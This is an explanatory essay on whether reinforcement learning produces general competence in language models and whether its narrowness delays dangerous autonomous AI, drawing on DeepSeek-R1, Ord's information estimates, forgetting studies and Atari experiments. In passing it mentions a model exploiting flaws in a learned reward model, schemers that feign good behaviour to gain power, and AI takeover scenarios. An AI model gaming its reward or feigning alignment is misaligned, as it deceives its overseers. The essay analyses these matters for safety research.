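# Why reinforcement learning is hard to make general, and whether this delays dangerous AI

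## Reinforcement learning, generality and the argument for longer timelines

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI systems by trial and reward. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training algorithm then makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In the 2010s RL produced programs that played Go and Atari video games far better than people do. Since 2024 AI companies have applied it on a growing scale to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and much of those models' skill at mathematics and programming comes from it.

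RL also has a reputation for producing specialized systems. A program trained with RL to master one game usually can't play another. Some people argue that if the method behind the most capable systems teaches only narrow skills, then AI that could do catastrophic harm on its own is further off than it looks, and researchers have more time to learn how to control it. Others reply that broader training or better methods will remove the difficulty, or already have.

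### Learning from reward

In a simple example of reinforcement learning, a program called the agent starts in the corner of a 25-square maze with one exit. At every square it moves north, south, east or west. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each move. Here the policy can be a table that gives the probability of each move at each square, with all probabilities starting at 25%. The environment is the maze, including its walls and its scoring rule, which gives a reward of −1 for every step. A run of 60 steps therefore scores −60, and a run of 12 steps scores −12. One complete run from the corner to the exit is called an episode.

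Nobody shows the agent the right move at any square, so it starts by wandering at random. After a short episode, the algorithm raises the probabilities of the moves the agent made, and after a long one it lowers them. This assigns credit crudely, because a short episode may still include a pointless detour, and one total for the whole episode isn't enough to tell which moves were good. Over many episodes these errors average out, and the table of probabilities leads the agent almost straight to the exit. The agent must also keep trying moves that look worse, or it will settle on the first tolerable route and miss better ones.

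If the exit moves to another corner, the table still leads to the old one, so the agent does worse than it did when it moved at random. It has learned only the solution to one maze. If the designers had instead used a neural network that takes in the surrounding walls, and had trained it on ten thousand different mazes, it might have learned something that works in a maze it has never seen. The dispute about RL and generality is over whether training on many tasks produces this kind of ability. Transfer is the change in performance on one task caused by training on another, and it can be negative, as it is for the agent whose exit has moved.

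### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model is first trained in a different way, called pre-training. The developer cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of predictions, the developer has a base model, which is broad because the text covers so many subjects. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, points out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that models learned about Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction without anyone setting out to teach them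 either subject.

RL comes afterwards, and its most important form is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. In the terms used for the maze, the policy is now the model, a move is the choice of the next token, and an episode is one complete attempt at a problem, from the first token of reasoning to the reward.

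The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published the procedure in enough detail to follow a single training step. The step takes 32 questions, and the model writes 16 separate attempts at each, every one of them up to 32,768 tokens long. Suppose that one question is a competition problem whose answer is a whole number, and that 4 of the 16 attempts reach it. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded a prescribed layout, which can be left aside here.) The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than its group:

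advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the change small, it caps how much any one step can gain by shifting the model's probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Training then moves on to the next 32 questions.

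If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. RLVR therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve sometimes, which is one reason it needs a capable base model.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying alternative approaches without being shown how. But the same training left it weak at writing and open-ended questions, and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek attributed this partly to the narrowness of the training, and built the released model with more kinds of data and a further stage of RL. No program can check the answers to everyday requests, so the company trained a second neural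 network to score helpfulness. DeepSeek used these scores in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

That contrast explains why the companies have concentrated on mathematics and code. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), observes that when people must grade every attempt, a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay to have graded, whereas with automatic grading the main limit is computing power. Tasks must also be easy to repeat. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), calls a task "grindable" if a developer can reset it and run it many times in parallel in a simulator. Fixing a bug in a copy of a program is grindable. Buying something on Amazon's real website is not, even though the result is easy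 to check, because Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Patel thinks this helps explain why models were slower to learn to use ordinary websites and applications than to write code.

### Three meanings of generality

Generality here means competence across many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not trained on. People who argue over whether RL produces it often have different things in mind.

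People sometimes call a system general when they mean that it has many skills. A developer can build such a system by sheer effort, making one environment for spreadsheets and another for web browsers and training the model in all of them. Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build these environments.

People sometimes call a system "general" to mean that it can handle tasks that are new to it. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo distinguishes agents that do well at many tasks because someone optimised them for each one from agents that can understand a new task with little or no training on it. The two may be hard to tell apart from the outside for a long time, because once an agent has been trained on enough tasks, few untrained ones are left to test it on.

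People sometimes use "generality" to mean learning a new job while doing it, as an employee does over the first six months. When this learning lasts, researchers call it continual learning, meaning that a model improves from experience after release through changes to its weights. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert warns against confusing it with frequent updates. A company that ships a better model every few months gives its customers something that feels like continual learning, but the model is not noticing and correcting its own failures. Current models do learn from the text they are given within a session, but they don't retain what they learned after it ends.

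These are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about RL confuses them. A high score on fifty varied benchmarks is evidence of many skills, but it may be evidence of nothing more if the developer built fifty matching environments. A model that solves a strange puzzle in one sitting has coped with something unfamiliar, but it may retain nothing from the puzzle the next day. Sceptics make a similar mistake when they infer that a model would fail at an unfamiliar task today because it cannot retain what it learned at work last week.

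### What a safety timeline measures

Most AI forecasts give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, and many are economic. For example, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines AGI as AI that could take over more than 95% of the economy's work from people at a competitive cost. For someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, the more important date may be when AI systems become able to cause catastrophic harm by acting on their own. The safety timeline is the time left until then, and so the time left to prepare.

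The distinction owes much to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. His *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) argues that what matters is the "point of no return", the day people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their power to do so, and that it could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI. His idea is broader than a safety timeline as defined here, because it includes cases in which people use AI persuasion tools to wreck public debate, where the AI need not act on its own. But his reasons for expecting a gap apply to both. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), also by Kokotajlo, notes that AI can speed up the whole economy only once it is cheaper than human labour and the necessary factories and products exist, while a political takeover might need only one very clever system that costs a million dollars a day to run.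 He grants that the economic speed-up could come first. An obstacle that delays AGI by ten years could therefore delay the danger by ten years, by two, or not at all.

### The argument

The case for longer safety timelines has four steps. They come from different writers, several of whom would reject the conclusion.

1. RL teaches narrowly: it improves the tasks in training and does little for others.
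2. An AI system that is dangerous on its own needs general competence at pursuing goals.
3. That competence must come largely from RL, because pre-training does not supply it.
4. No cheap remedy for the narrowness of RL is near.

Therefore dangerous autonomous systems will arrive later than the recent pace of progress suggests.

The usual evidence that RL is narrow comes from games. Ord recalls that Google's AI company DeepMind hoped its Atari system would use what it learned in one game to help with others, but found that training on one game usually impeded learning another. He hypothesizes that language models will show the same narrowness as RL takes up more of their training, with strong results on the subjects that companies choose and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. Patel suggests that training may also fail to carry over to tasks with a longer horizon, meaning their length in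 steps, tokens or the time a skilled person would need. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and Patel wonders how training on office tasks could prepare a model to build a business if even short tasks do not prepare it for long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since Amodei was talking about the length of text a model handles, not the difficulty of plans. The main counterargument is that some habits a model learns in mathematics and code, such as noticing a mistake and going back, are useful almost everywhere, so training on a few subjects can improve many. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the group-comparison method described above, did report gains outside the domain of its RL training, though the outside tasks were still mathematical.

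One argument that danger requires general competence is that a system trying to escape control or seize resources would meet obstacles absent from its training environments, including people trying to stop it. Ngo makes a related point in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, arguing that the problem grows as policies learn goals that generalize to a wider range of new environments. A superhuman Go program has no goals beyond the board. However, Kokotajlo's scenarios suggest that a few strategically useful skills, in politics or war for instance, could be enough to cause a catastrophe long before a system is competent at most things.

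The argument that such competence must come from RL is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate text, and people seldom write down every step of a long piece of work, including the false starts and recoveries. Alex Turner, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), finds it implausible that larger networks with ordinary pre-training and a little RL from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers) would produce a schemer, a system that feigns good behaviour in order to gain power later. He explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, as companies have since been doing. Steven Byrnes worries about those systems, and in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* he predicts that one prominent plan for powerful agents built around RL would yield something like a human sociopath, cooperative only while that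 serves its interests. The opposing view of where competence comes from is that pre-training already supplies most of it, so a modest amount of RL, or inference scaling (letting a trained model use more computation on each problem), could be enough for a model to act on it.

The last step of the argument concerns remedies, and the length of any delay depends on it. Winning a court case or an election takes months or years, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times to see which move mattered. A model would have to learn such work from scarce experience, and training by adjusting weights uses experience very inefficiently. Patel's example is the code editor Cursor, whose suggestion model does learn continually from its users, but does so by making the same prediction, which edits they will accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. The labs still expect millions of tasks in thousands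 of different environments to produce a general problem-solver, and Patel himself lists candidate methods for learning on the job and sketches how they might be working by the end of 2027.

The conclusion holds only if every step does. If pre-training supplies the missing competence, it matters little how narrow the skills learned through RL are, and if a few skills are enough for catastrophe, those may be exactly the ones a model learns through RL. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that dangerous AI would arrive later than it otherwise would, which could still be early if the original date was very early.

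Patel's sceptical argument is that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make it pointless to build skills into them one environment at a time, or they will not, and AGI is not imminent. This has some force as an argument about AGI, though a company might reasonably build in skills now to earn money or to automate the research that leads to better learners. It shows that dangerous AI is not imminent only if we also assume that a system must learn as people do to be dangerous, and the argument gives no reason to believe that.

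### Narrow skills and low yield

Critics often complain both that RL yields narrow skills and that it yields too little per unit of compute, the computation that training consumes. Ord makes both complaints and links them. He estimates that RL on long tasks gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of compute than pre-training does, and he guesses that this shortage makes the model's skills narrower. He may be right, but either complaint could be true without the other, and they have different consequences.

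If RL were narrow but inexpensive, developers would have to train skills one at a time, and progress would be fast only where someone had built an environment. A determined company could still cover many skills by paying for more environments, and more varied training or better transfer would make RL less narrow. If RL were broad but expensive, training that improved a model's mathematics would also improve its work in law and logistics, but progress in all three would slow once the training budget stopped growing. Developers would then need a reward that carries more information or an algorithm that wastes less of it.

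The claim that RL teaches narrowly and the claim that it teaches little also call for different evidence. To test for narrowness, researchers can train a model on some tasks and measure it on others. To test for low yield, they can increase the compute and measure how fast performance rises on the training tasks. In DeepSeek's experiment, the large gain on the AIME is hard to reconcile with the claim that RL teaches little, while the poor writing fits the claim that it teaches narrowly. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, called RLVR the major new stage of training in 2025 and said it offered so much capability per dollar that it absorbed compute meant for pre-training (quoted in Willison 2025). This seems to contradict the low-yield claim, but it may only reflect where the companies were starting from, since they had spent little on RL before and multiplying a small budget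 by ten costs little.

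## Theory: how much a model can learn from a reward

Ord argues that models learn little from RL and that what they learn is narrow. Both claims depend on one estimate of how much information a model receives in training, measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The estimate is simple enough to redo by hand, and most of the disagreement is over what follows from it.

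### Counting bits

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord starts with pre-training. An untrained model has to pick the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, so seeing the right one removes about 16 bits of uncertainty (log₂ of the vocabulary size). Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11. Once it can also use the preceding text, most tokens are easy to predict and the figure is about 3, which Ord takes as typical of most of pre-training. As a check, he estimates that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can store 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That leaves room for 3 bits per token. The match surprised him, and he guesses that waste in learning and waste in storage happen to cancel.

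In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model has to finish a whole episode before it learns anything, and then it learns at most 1 bit. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for the first reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. He puts pre-training at 16 bits per token early on and 3 bits later, or 160,000 and 30,000 times as much. For software tasks that would take a person an hour or two, he guesses that episodes are a million tokens long, which raises the ratios to 16 million and 3 million. His headline range is lower, at a thousand to a million. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of fine-tuning experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a similar argument, with a gap of about a thousandfold for episodes of thousands of tokens.

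By the same calculation, the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's experiment supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, a model gets that much information from 1.8 million tokens of text, roughly a dozen novels. Yet those attempts produced the model's large gain on the AIME, which nobody would expect from training on a dozen novels.

If anything, counting tokens makes RL look more efficient than it is. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently than processing an existing text all at once.

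### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A pass/fail reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in the reward is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit. At p = 0.1 it is 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.066 + 0.014 = 0.08 bits. A success at p = 0.01 provides 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 are predictable failures that provide very little information. The table combines these figures with the two episode lengths and assumes that pre-training provides 3 bits per token.

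| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Pre-training's advantage per token, 10,000-token episodes | Pre-training's advantage per token, 1,000,000-token episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 30,000 times | 3 million times |
| 10% | 0.47 | 64,000 times | 6.4 million times |
| 1% | 0.08 | 370,000 times | 37 million times |

DeepSeek's method of comparing 16 attempts at each question shows the same effect. The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail. At a success rate of 50%, this almost never happens. At 10%, all 16 attempts fail about 19% of the time, and at 1% they all fail about 85% of the time.

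The formula is symmetrical, so a model learns as little from a task it gets right 99% of the time as from one it gets right 1% of the time. Ord notes that this could be a problem when using RL to make a model more reliable, since many practical uses need success rates above 99%. It also limits how much training on shorter tasks can help with the length problem, because the model may already be good at those tasks.

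The formula also quantifies how much RL depends on a capable base model. An untrained model guessing one token out of 50,000 would be right once in 50,000 tries, and each try would yield about 0.0003 bits. Being shown the answer yields 15.6 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* cites this dependence as a reason for the growth of "mid-training", in which developers continue next-token prediction on text that resembles the behaviour they want. Ordinary web text contains few examples of an agent working through a long task. Mid-training supplies them efficiently, which leaves RL with less to change.

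### One reward for thousands of choices

As in the maze, one reward for a whole episode doesn't show which choices mattered, a difficulty that researchers call credit assignment. In the basic form of the method, known as policy gradient, the training algorithm changes the weights in the direction

average over attempts of [ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability the model gave that token, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the token more likely. R is the reward for the whole attempt, or in DeepSeek's version the advantage, and the same R multiplies every term. If a model misreads a problem, spends 3,000 tokens on the wrong question, notices the mistake, and answers correctly after 10,000, the algorithm makes both the misreading and the recovery more likely.

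Averaging over many attempts corrects this, but the less a choice matters, the more attempts it takes. Suppose the model checks its work in half of its attempts, and checking raises its success rate from 45% to 55%. It takes about 400 attempts for that difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. If checking adds only one percentage point, it takes about 40,000 attempts. A month-long project involves a great many decisions that each change the odds of success slightly, and repeating it that many times is far from feasible.

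This may affect the kind of skill that RL teaches as well as the amount. A trick that solves one type of problem quickly raises the rewards for that type, while the effect of a habit that helps a little with everything takes longer to detect. But every task in the training set provides evidence for the habit, and only one type provides evidence for the trick, so a varied training set should favour the habit. Some researchers try to measure directly how much each token contributes to a correct answer. *IAPO* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses such estimates to train models to reason more briefly.

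### What a reward bit is worth

Ord notes that his numbers are upper limits, so the higher limit for pre-training doesn't guarantee that a model learns more from it. Developers can also give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Even all 32, spread over 10,000 tokens, would give RL less than 1/900 of pre-training's maximum information per token. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

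That last caveat has become the main reply to the estimate. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which its author labels speculative, explains the matter in terms of signal and noise. Pre-training rewards the prediction of every token, but most tokens have little to do with whether a piece of reasoning works, so nearly all of that information is noise for a model meant to solve problems. RL provides far less information, but all of it bears on success. According to the post, RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. With steps the size of DeepSeek's, that is at most 5,120 bits, about the size of a paragraph of plain text.

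Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights and let training adjust only a handful of numbers, which a fixed random formula spread across the network. They compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples token by token. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model started at 76%. With 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes in all), RL raised the score to 91% and supervised fine-tuning to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. They argue that supervised training has to store everything in a demonstration, including the phrasing, because nothing marks which parts matter, while in RL the features that go with success accumulate over repeated attempts and the rest cancels out.

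An improvement that fits in 26 bytes can't contain much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Morris and colleagues make the same point about Qwen, which may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Qwen needed fewer adjustable numbers than Meta's Llama at every size they tried. Thinking Machines used Llama because of Qwen's possible exposure to similar problems, and still found that RL with a very small set of adjustable weights matched RL on the whole network. The training run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so it supplied at most about 320,000 bits, and the small set had 3 million weights to store them.

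The signal-to-noise reply therefore explains how RL can achieve so much with so little information from rewards, if the behaviour the developer wants is only a few bits away from what the base model already does. Learning a language from scratch takes far more than a few bits, and the blog post concedes that RL could never teach one. Nobody has measured how many bits separate a current base model from, say, competence at running a company.

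### From scarce information to narrow skills

Ord also uses his hypothesis that RL will bring fewer unplanned abilities to explain how RL succeeds with so little information. He thinks a model can still learn the subjects chosen for training in depth, but that the shortage of information makes its abilities narrower.

The hypothesis doesn't follow from the estimate alone. The estimate limits how much a model can learn from a given number of episodes, but a small amount of information can be useful in many fields. For example, "Check each step before going on" is a short instruction that would improve work in both law and algebra.

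Learning theory even gives a reason to expect the opposite of narrowness, at least on a small scale. If L bits are enough to write down everything that training changed, and the training set has m problems, then with 95% confidence the model's error rate on new problems from the same source exceeds its error rate in training by no more than

√((L ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2m)

A change of 26 bytes is 208 bits, and GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so the gap is at most about 10 percentage points if the base model hadn't seen the problems before. For a change to all 7.6 billion weights, the formula gives a limit far above 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) use this kind of reasoning to get meaningful guarantees for RL with verifiable rewards. They train a large model without restricting the size of the update, then compress what it learned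 into a few kilobytes. A model that has absorbed so few bits hasn't had room to memorize its training problems. But the guarantee covers only new problems from the same source, and Ord is worried about other subjects.

A simpler explanation for the narrow skills RL produces is that it rewards narrow tasks. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that RL gives a strong signal on the chosen tasks and none on any other, whereas predicting an ordinary sentence trains a model on many small tasks at once. On this view, pre-training doesn't generalize especially far either, and only seems to because the text covers so much. If so, giving a model a thousand times more information about each mathematics problem would make it better at mathematics but not at other tasks.

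The estimate does support a weaker version of Ord's hypothesis, that long episodes make it expensive to train on many subjects. Suppose a company has the budget for a trillion tokens of RL and wants to cover a thousand subjects. With 10,000-token episodes, it gets 100,000 attempts in each subject. With million-token episodes, it gets only 1,000, or about 60 problems at 16 attempts each. With episodes that long, it would have to choose between covering many subjects and practicing each one thoroughly. But this assumes that practice in one subject doesn't help with the others. If it does, the company needs to train on far fewer subjects. Whether RL is narrow therefore depends on how much practice transfers between subjects, which can't be calculated from the number of bits and has to be measured by experiment.

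### Forgetting

Ord's hypothesis is about new abilities that RL fails to add. RL might also erase abilities that the model gained in pre-training, which would narrow it more directly. Patel, who had earlier argued that models learn much less per sample from RL than from supervised training, has since suggested that this may be an advantage. He argues that if RL changes only what it must to get the outcome right, it leaves the rest of the model's knowledge intact. He points to reports that RL's changes to the weights are sparse, meaning that most weights don't change at all.

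Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, using a 3-billion-weight Qwen model for mathematics, science questions and software tools, and also a simulated robot task. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. Scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly moved as RL improved the new skill, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the benchmarks.

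The amount of forgetting correlated with how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

RL changes a model less than training on demonstrations does, because RL trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If RL rewards its successes until it always succeeds, it will use A 75% of the time and B 25%, the same ratio as before. If it instead learns from demonstrations that all use B, it will use B every time. The KL divergence from the original model is 1.3 bits after RL and 3.3 bits after the demonstrations. Shenfeld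 and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient RL reaches the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed. Their theorem uses this version of KL divergence, while their experiments used the reverse version.

Their results support Patel's conclusion but undercut his mechanism. The changes were sparse because the common 16-bit number format is too coarse to record very small updates, which are lost to rounding. When they repeated the training in a 32-bit format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared. There is also nothing special about reward itself. Supervised training on examples chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than RL did. On the science task, training on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full RL. This counts against part of the evidence in the signal-to-noise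 post, which claims that such training falls well short of RL.

Several papers from 2026 suggest the same thing. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that RL left more of a small model's internal circuits intact than supervised training did, though the model learned the new task more slowly with RL. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a negligible loss of instruction-following after RL. In the theoretical setting of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while supervised training strengthens only the demonstrated ones. But in the same paper, a Qwen model given supervised training beat the RL models on a test of graduate-level science, which its training had not covered.

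The contrast with supervised training now looks weaker. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons came from aggressive training settings. In a tool-use task, smaller training steps and smaller batches lowered supervised training's score on the new skill by about 1 percentage point but preserved about 9 points on the old ones. In another case, gently tuned supervised training matched RL on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, so poor tuning may not explain all of their result, and most of the newer comparisons test supervised training against a method other than RL. Still, the safest conclusion is that RL usually causes little forgetting, and that careful supervised training can do the same.

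For generality, the finding about RL matters more than the contrast, because a developer who can add skills one after another without losing the old ones can build a broad system through narrow training, as long as someone pays for it. But a model that knows as much law after training on mathematics as it did before has shown no transfer. The language models in these experiments were also small, with at most 14 billion weights where the papers give a size, and commercial training runs are far longer.

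### When new surroundings hide information

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a different argument for the narrowness of RL, one that doesn't involve counting bits. They consider an agent that trains in a limited number of situations and then meets a new one. They claim that the best behaviour in training can be wrong in the new situation, even if that situation is of the same general kind and the agent can see everything it needs.

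One example from Ghosh and colleagues is a game in which an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess costs a point, and the agent keeps guessing at the same picture until it gets it right. With enough practice on a fixed set of pictures, it learns every label and never needs a second guess. Suppose it then sees a new picture and, from what it has learned, the item is a shirt with probability 60%, a coat with 30% and a dress with 10%. A sensible player guesses "shirt", then "coat", then "dress", and loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points on average. The trained agent guesses "shirt", and if that is wrong it guesses "shirt" again, because its policy depends only on the picture, which hasn't changed. If the game stops after 20 guesses, it loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. When Ghosh and colleagues ran the game with a standard RL algorithm, the agent repeated its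 wrong guesses in this way.

Training could not have taught the agent to make a good second guess, because it already knew the training pictures and so never earned a reward for one. In principle the picture determines the label, which makes the task fully observed. But the agent's limited experience fits several different rules for labelling pictures, and it can't see which of them is true. In effect, part of the task is hidden, which calls for different behaviour, namely trying things, remembering what failed and hedging. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task with hidden information, and "epistemic" means that what is hidden comes from the agent's own ignorance. They prove that the best policy for a new situation may include actions that are not the best in any of the situations the agent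 considers possible. In another of their examples, a robot looking for the otters in a zoo does best in every training zoo by following the map, which it has learned to read perfectly there. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and would often do better to look through the windows.

They also tried a remedy on four video games whose levels a program generates. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels, with a penalty for differing from one another, and combined them so that the resulting policy could still take any action that one of them favoured. On new levels, this clearly beat a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm got worse at new mazes as training went on, and ended up doing worse than the random policy it had started from.

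Language models avoid part of this problem. They can see their earlier attempts within an episode, so they can at least notice that "shirt" has failed. Developers also train them on problems they often get wrong, where recovering from a mistake earns a reward. The argument applies more strongly to long tasks in elaborate simulated workplaces, which are expensive to build. If a company has only a few of these workplaces and runs each one thousands of times, a model can learn where everything is and no longer need to look. A more informative reward would not prevent this, and might only make the model memorize the workplace sooner.

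## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

RL got its reputation for narrowness from games, which are also a good place to test whether that reputation is deserved. When researchers train an agent from scratch in a simulator, they know exactly what it has practised, which they can't know for a model trained on much of the internet. The results are more mixed than the reputation suggests, and they changed a good deal once researchers began to vary the number of different tasks an agent practised.

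### One method, many specialists

DeepMind's first famous Atari system, the Deep Q-Network (DQN) of 2015, learned from the screen image and the score, and the same design and settings worked for dozens of games. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game. As Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not". Nothing a network learned in Pong was used for Breakout, although both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle.

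Board games followed the same pattern. AlphaZero beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that AlphaZero trained separately on each game. Ord adds, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that DeepMind's superhuman Go agent couldn't have played tic-tac-toe against a child. That is true, but it is weak evidence about learning, because the Go network takes in a 19-by-19 board and outputs a point on that board. It couldn't have taken in a tic-tac-toe position or chosen a move in one, however much general skill it had learned.

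A forum essay, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, makes a similar point about MuZero, a later DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th. The essay is right that being able to do many tasks is different from being able to handle new ones. But MuZero also used a separate network for each game, so the example isn't evidence about how a single network that had learned all 57 would handle a new one. Researchers had been trying to build such a network for years.

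### Learning several games at once

Early attempts to train one network on several tasks went badly. *Policy Distillation* (2015) reports that a DQN trained on several Atari games in turn generally did worse than networks trained on one game each, even when it had a separate output layer for every game. *Distral* (2017) attributes some poor results in a 3D first-person world to the same problem, which is that learning one task interferes with learning another.

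One cause is that different tasks can require opposite changes to the same weights. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy. Suppose a network has only two weights, and task A would improve fastest if the weights moved in the direction (3, 1), and task B if they moved in the direction (−1, 1). A step in either direction makes the other task worse. Adding the two directions gives (2, 2), which helps A and does nothing for B. The paper's method first removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves (2, 2) for A and (−0.4, 1.2) for B. The sum is now (1.6, 3.2), which helps A as much as before and also helps B.

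In Atari, much of the interference had a duller cause. The size of each update depends on the size of the rewards, so a game that pays thousands of points drowns out a game that pays one or two. Developers often cap every reward at 1, but then a game that pays often still outweighs one that pays rarely. Hessel and colleagues instead kept a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game (a return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less) and trained on

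normalized return = (return − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose returns are typically 10, give or take 5, in one game and 10,000, give or take 5,000, in another. A return at the top of the range is 5 points above typical in the first game and 5,000 above in the second. Normalization turns both differences into 1.

With this change, a single network reached a median score of 110.7% across 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. Nobody told the network which game it was playing. Without the change, the same system scored 59.7%. When Hessel and colleagues used the original rewards with no cap, the system scored 107.0% with the change and 0.3% without it.

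DeepSeek's method for language models normalizes rewards in the same way, separately for each question. This kind of training therefore has some protection against the problem that did so much damage in Atari, which is a reason not to assume that the early failures would occur in all RL.

Another way to avoid the interference is to train specialists first and combine them afterwards. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained an expert for each of eight Atari games, then trained one network to imitate all eight. The combined network came close to expert level on seven of the games. Its performance levelled off after about 5 million frames of each game, while the experts had needed up to 50 million. It was also no larger than a single expert, so a network of that size can evidently handle eight games, and the difficulty was in learning them all at once by trial and reward.

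### Carrying skill to a new game

Those results are all from games the network trained on. To test transfer, Parisotto and colleagues trained a larger network to imitate experts at 13 games, then trained it with RL on each of seven others. They compared it with a network that started from random weights.

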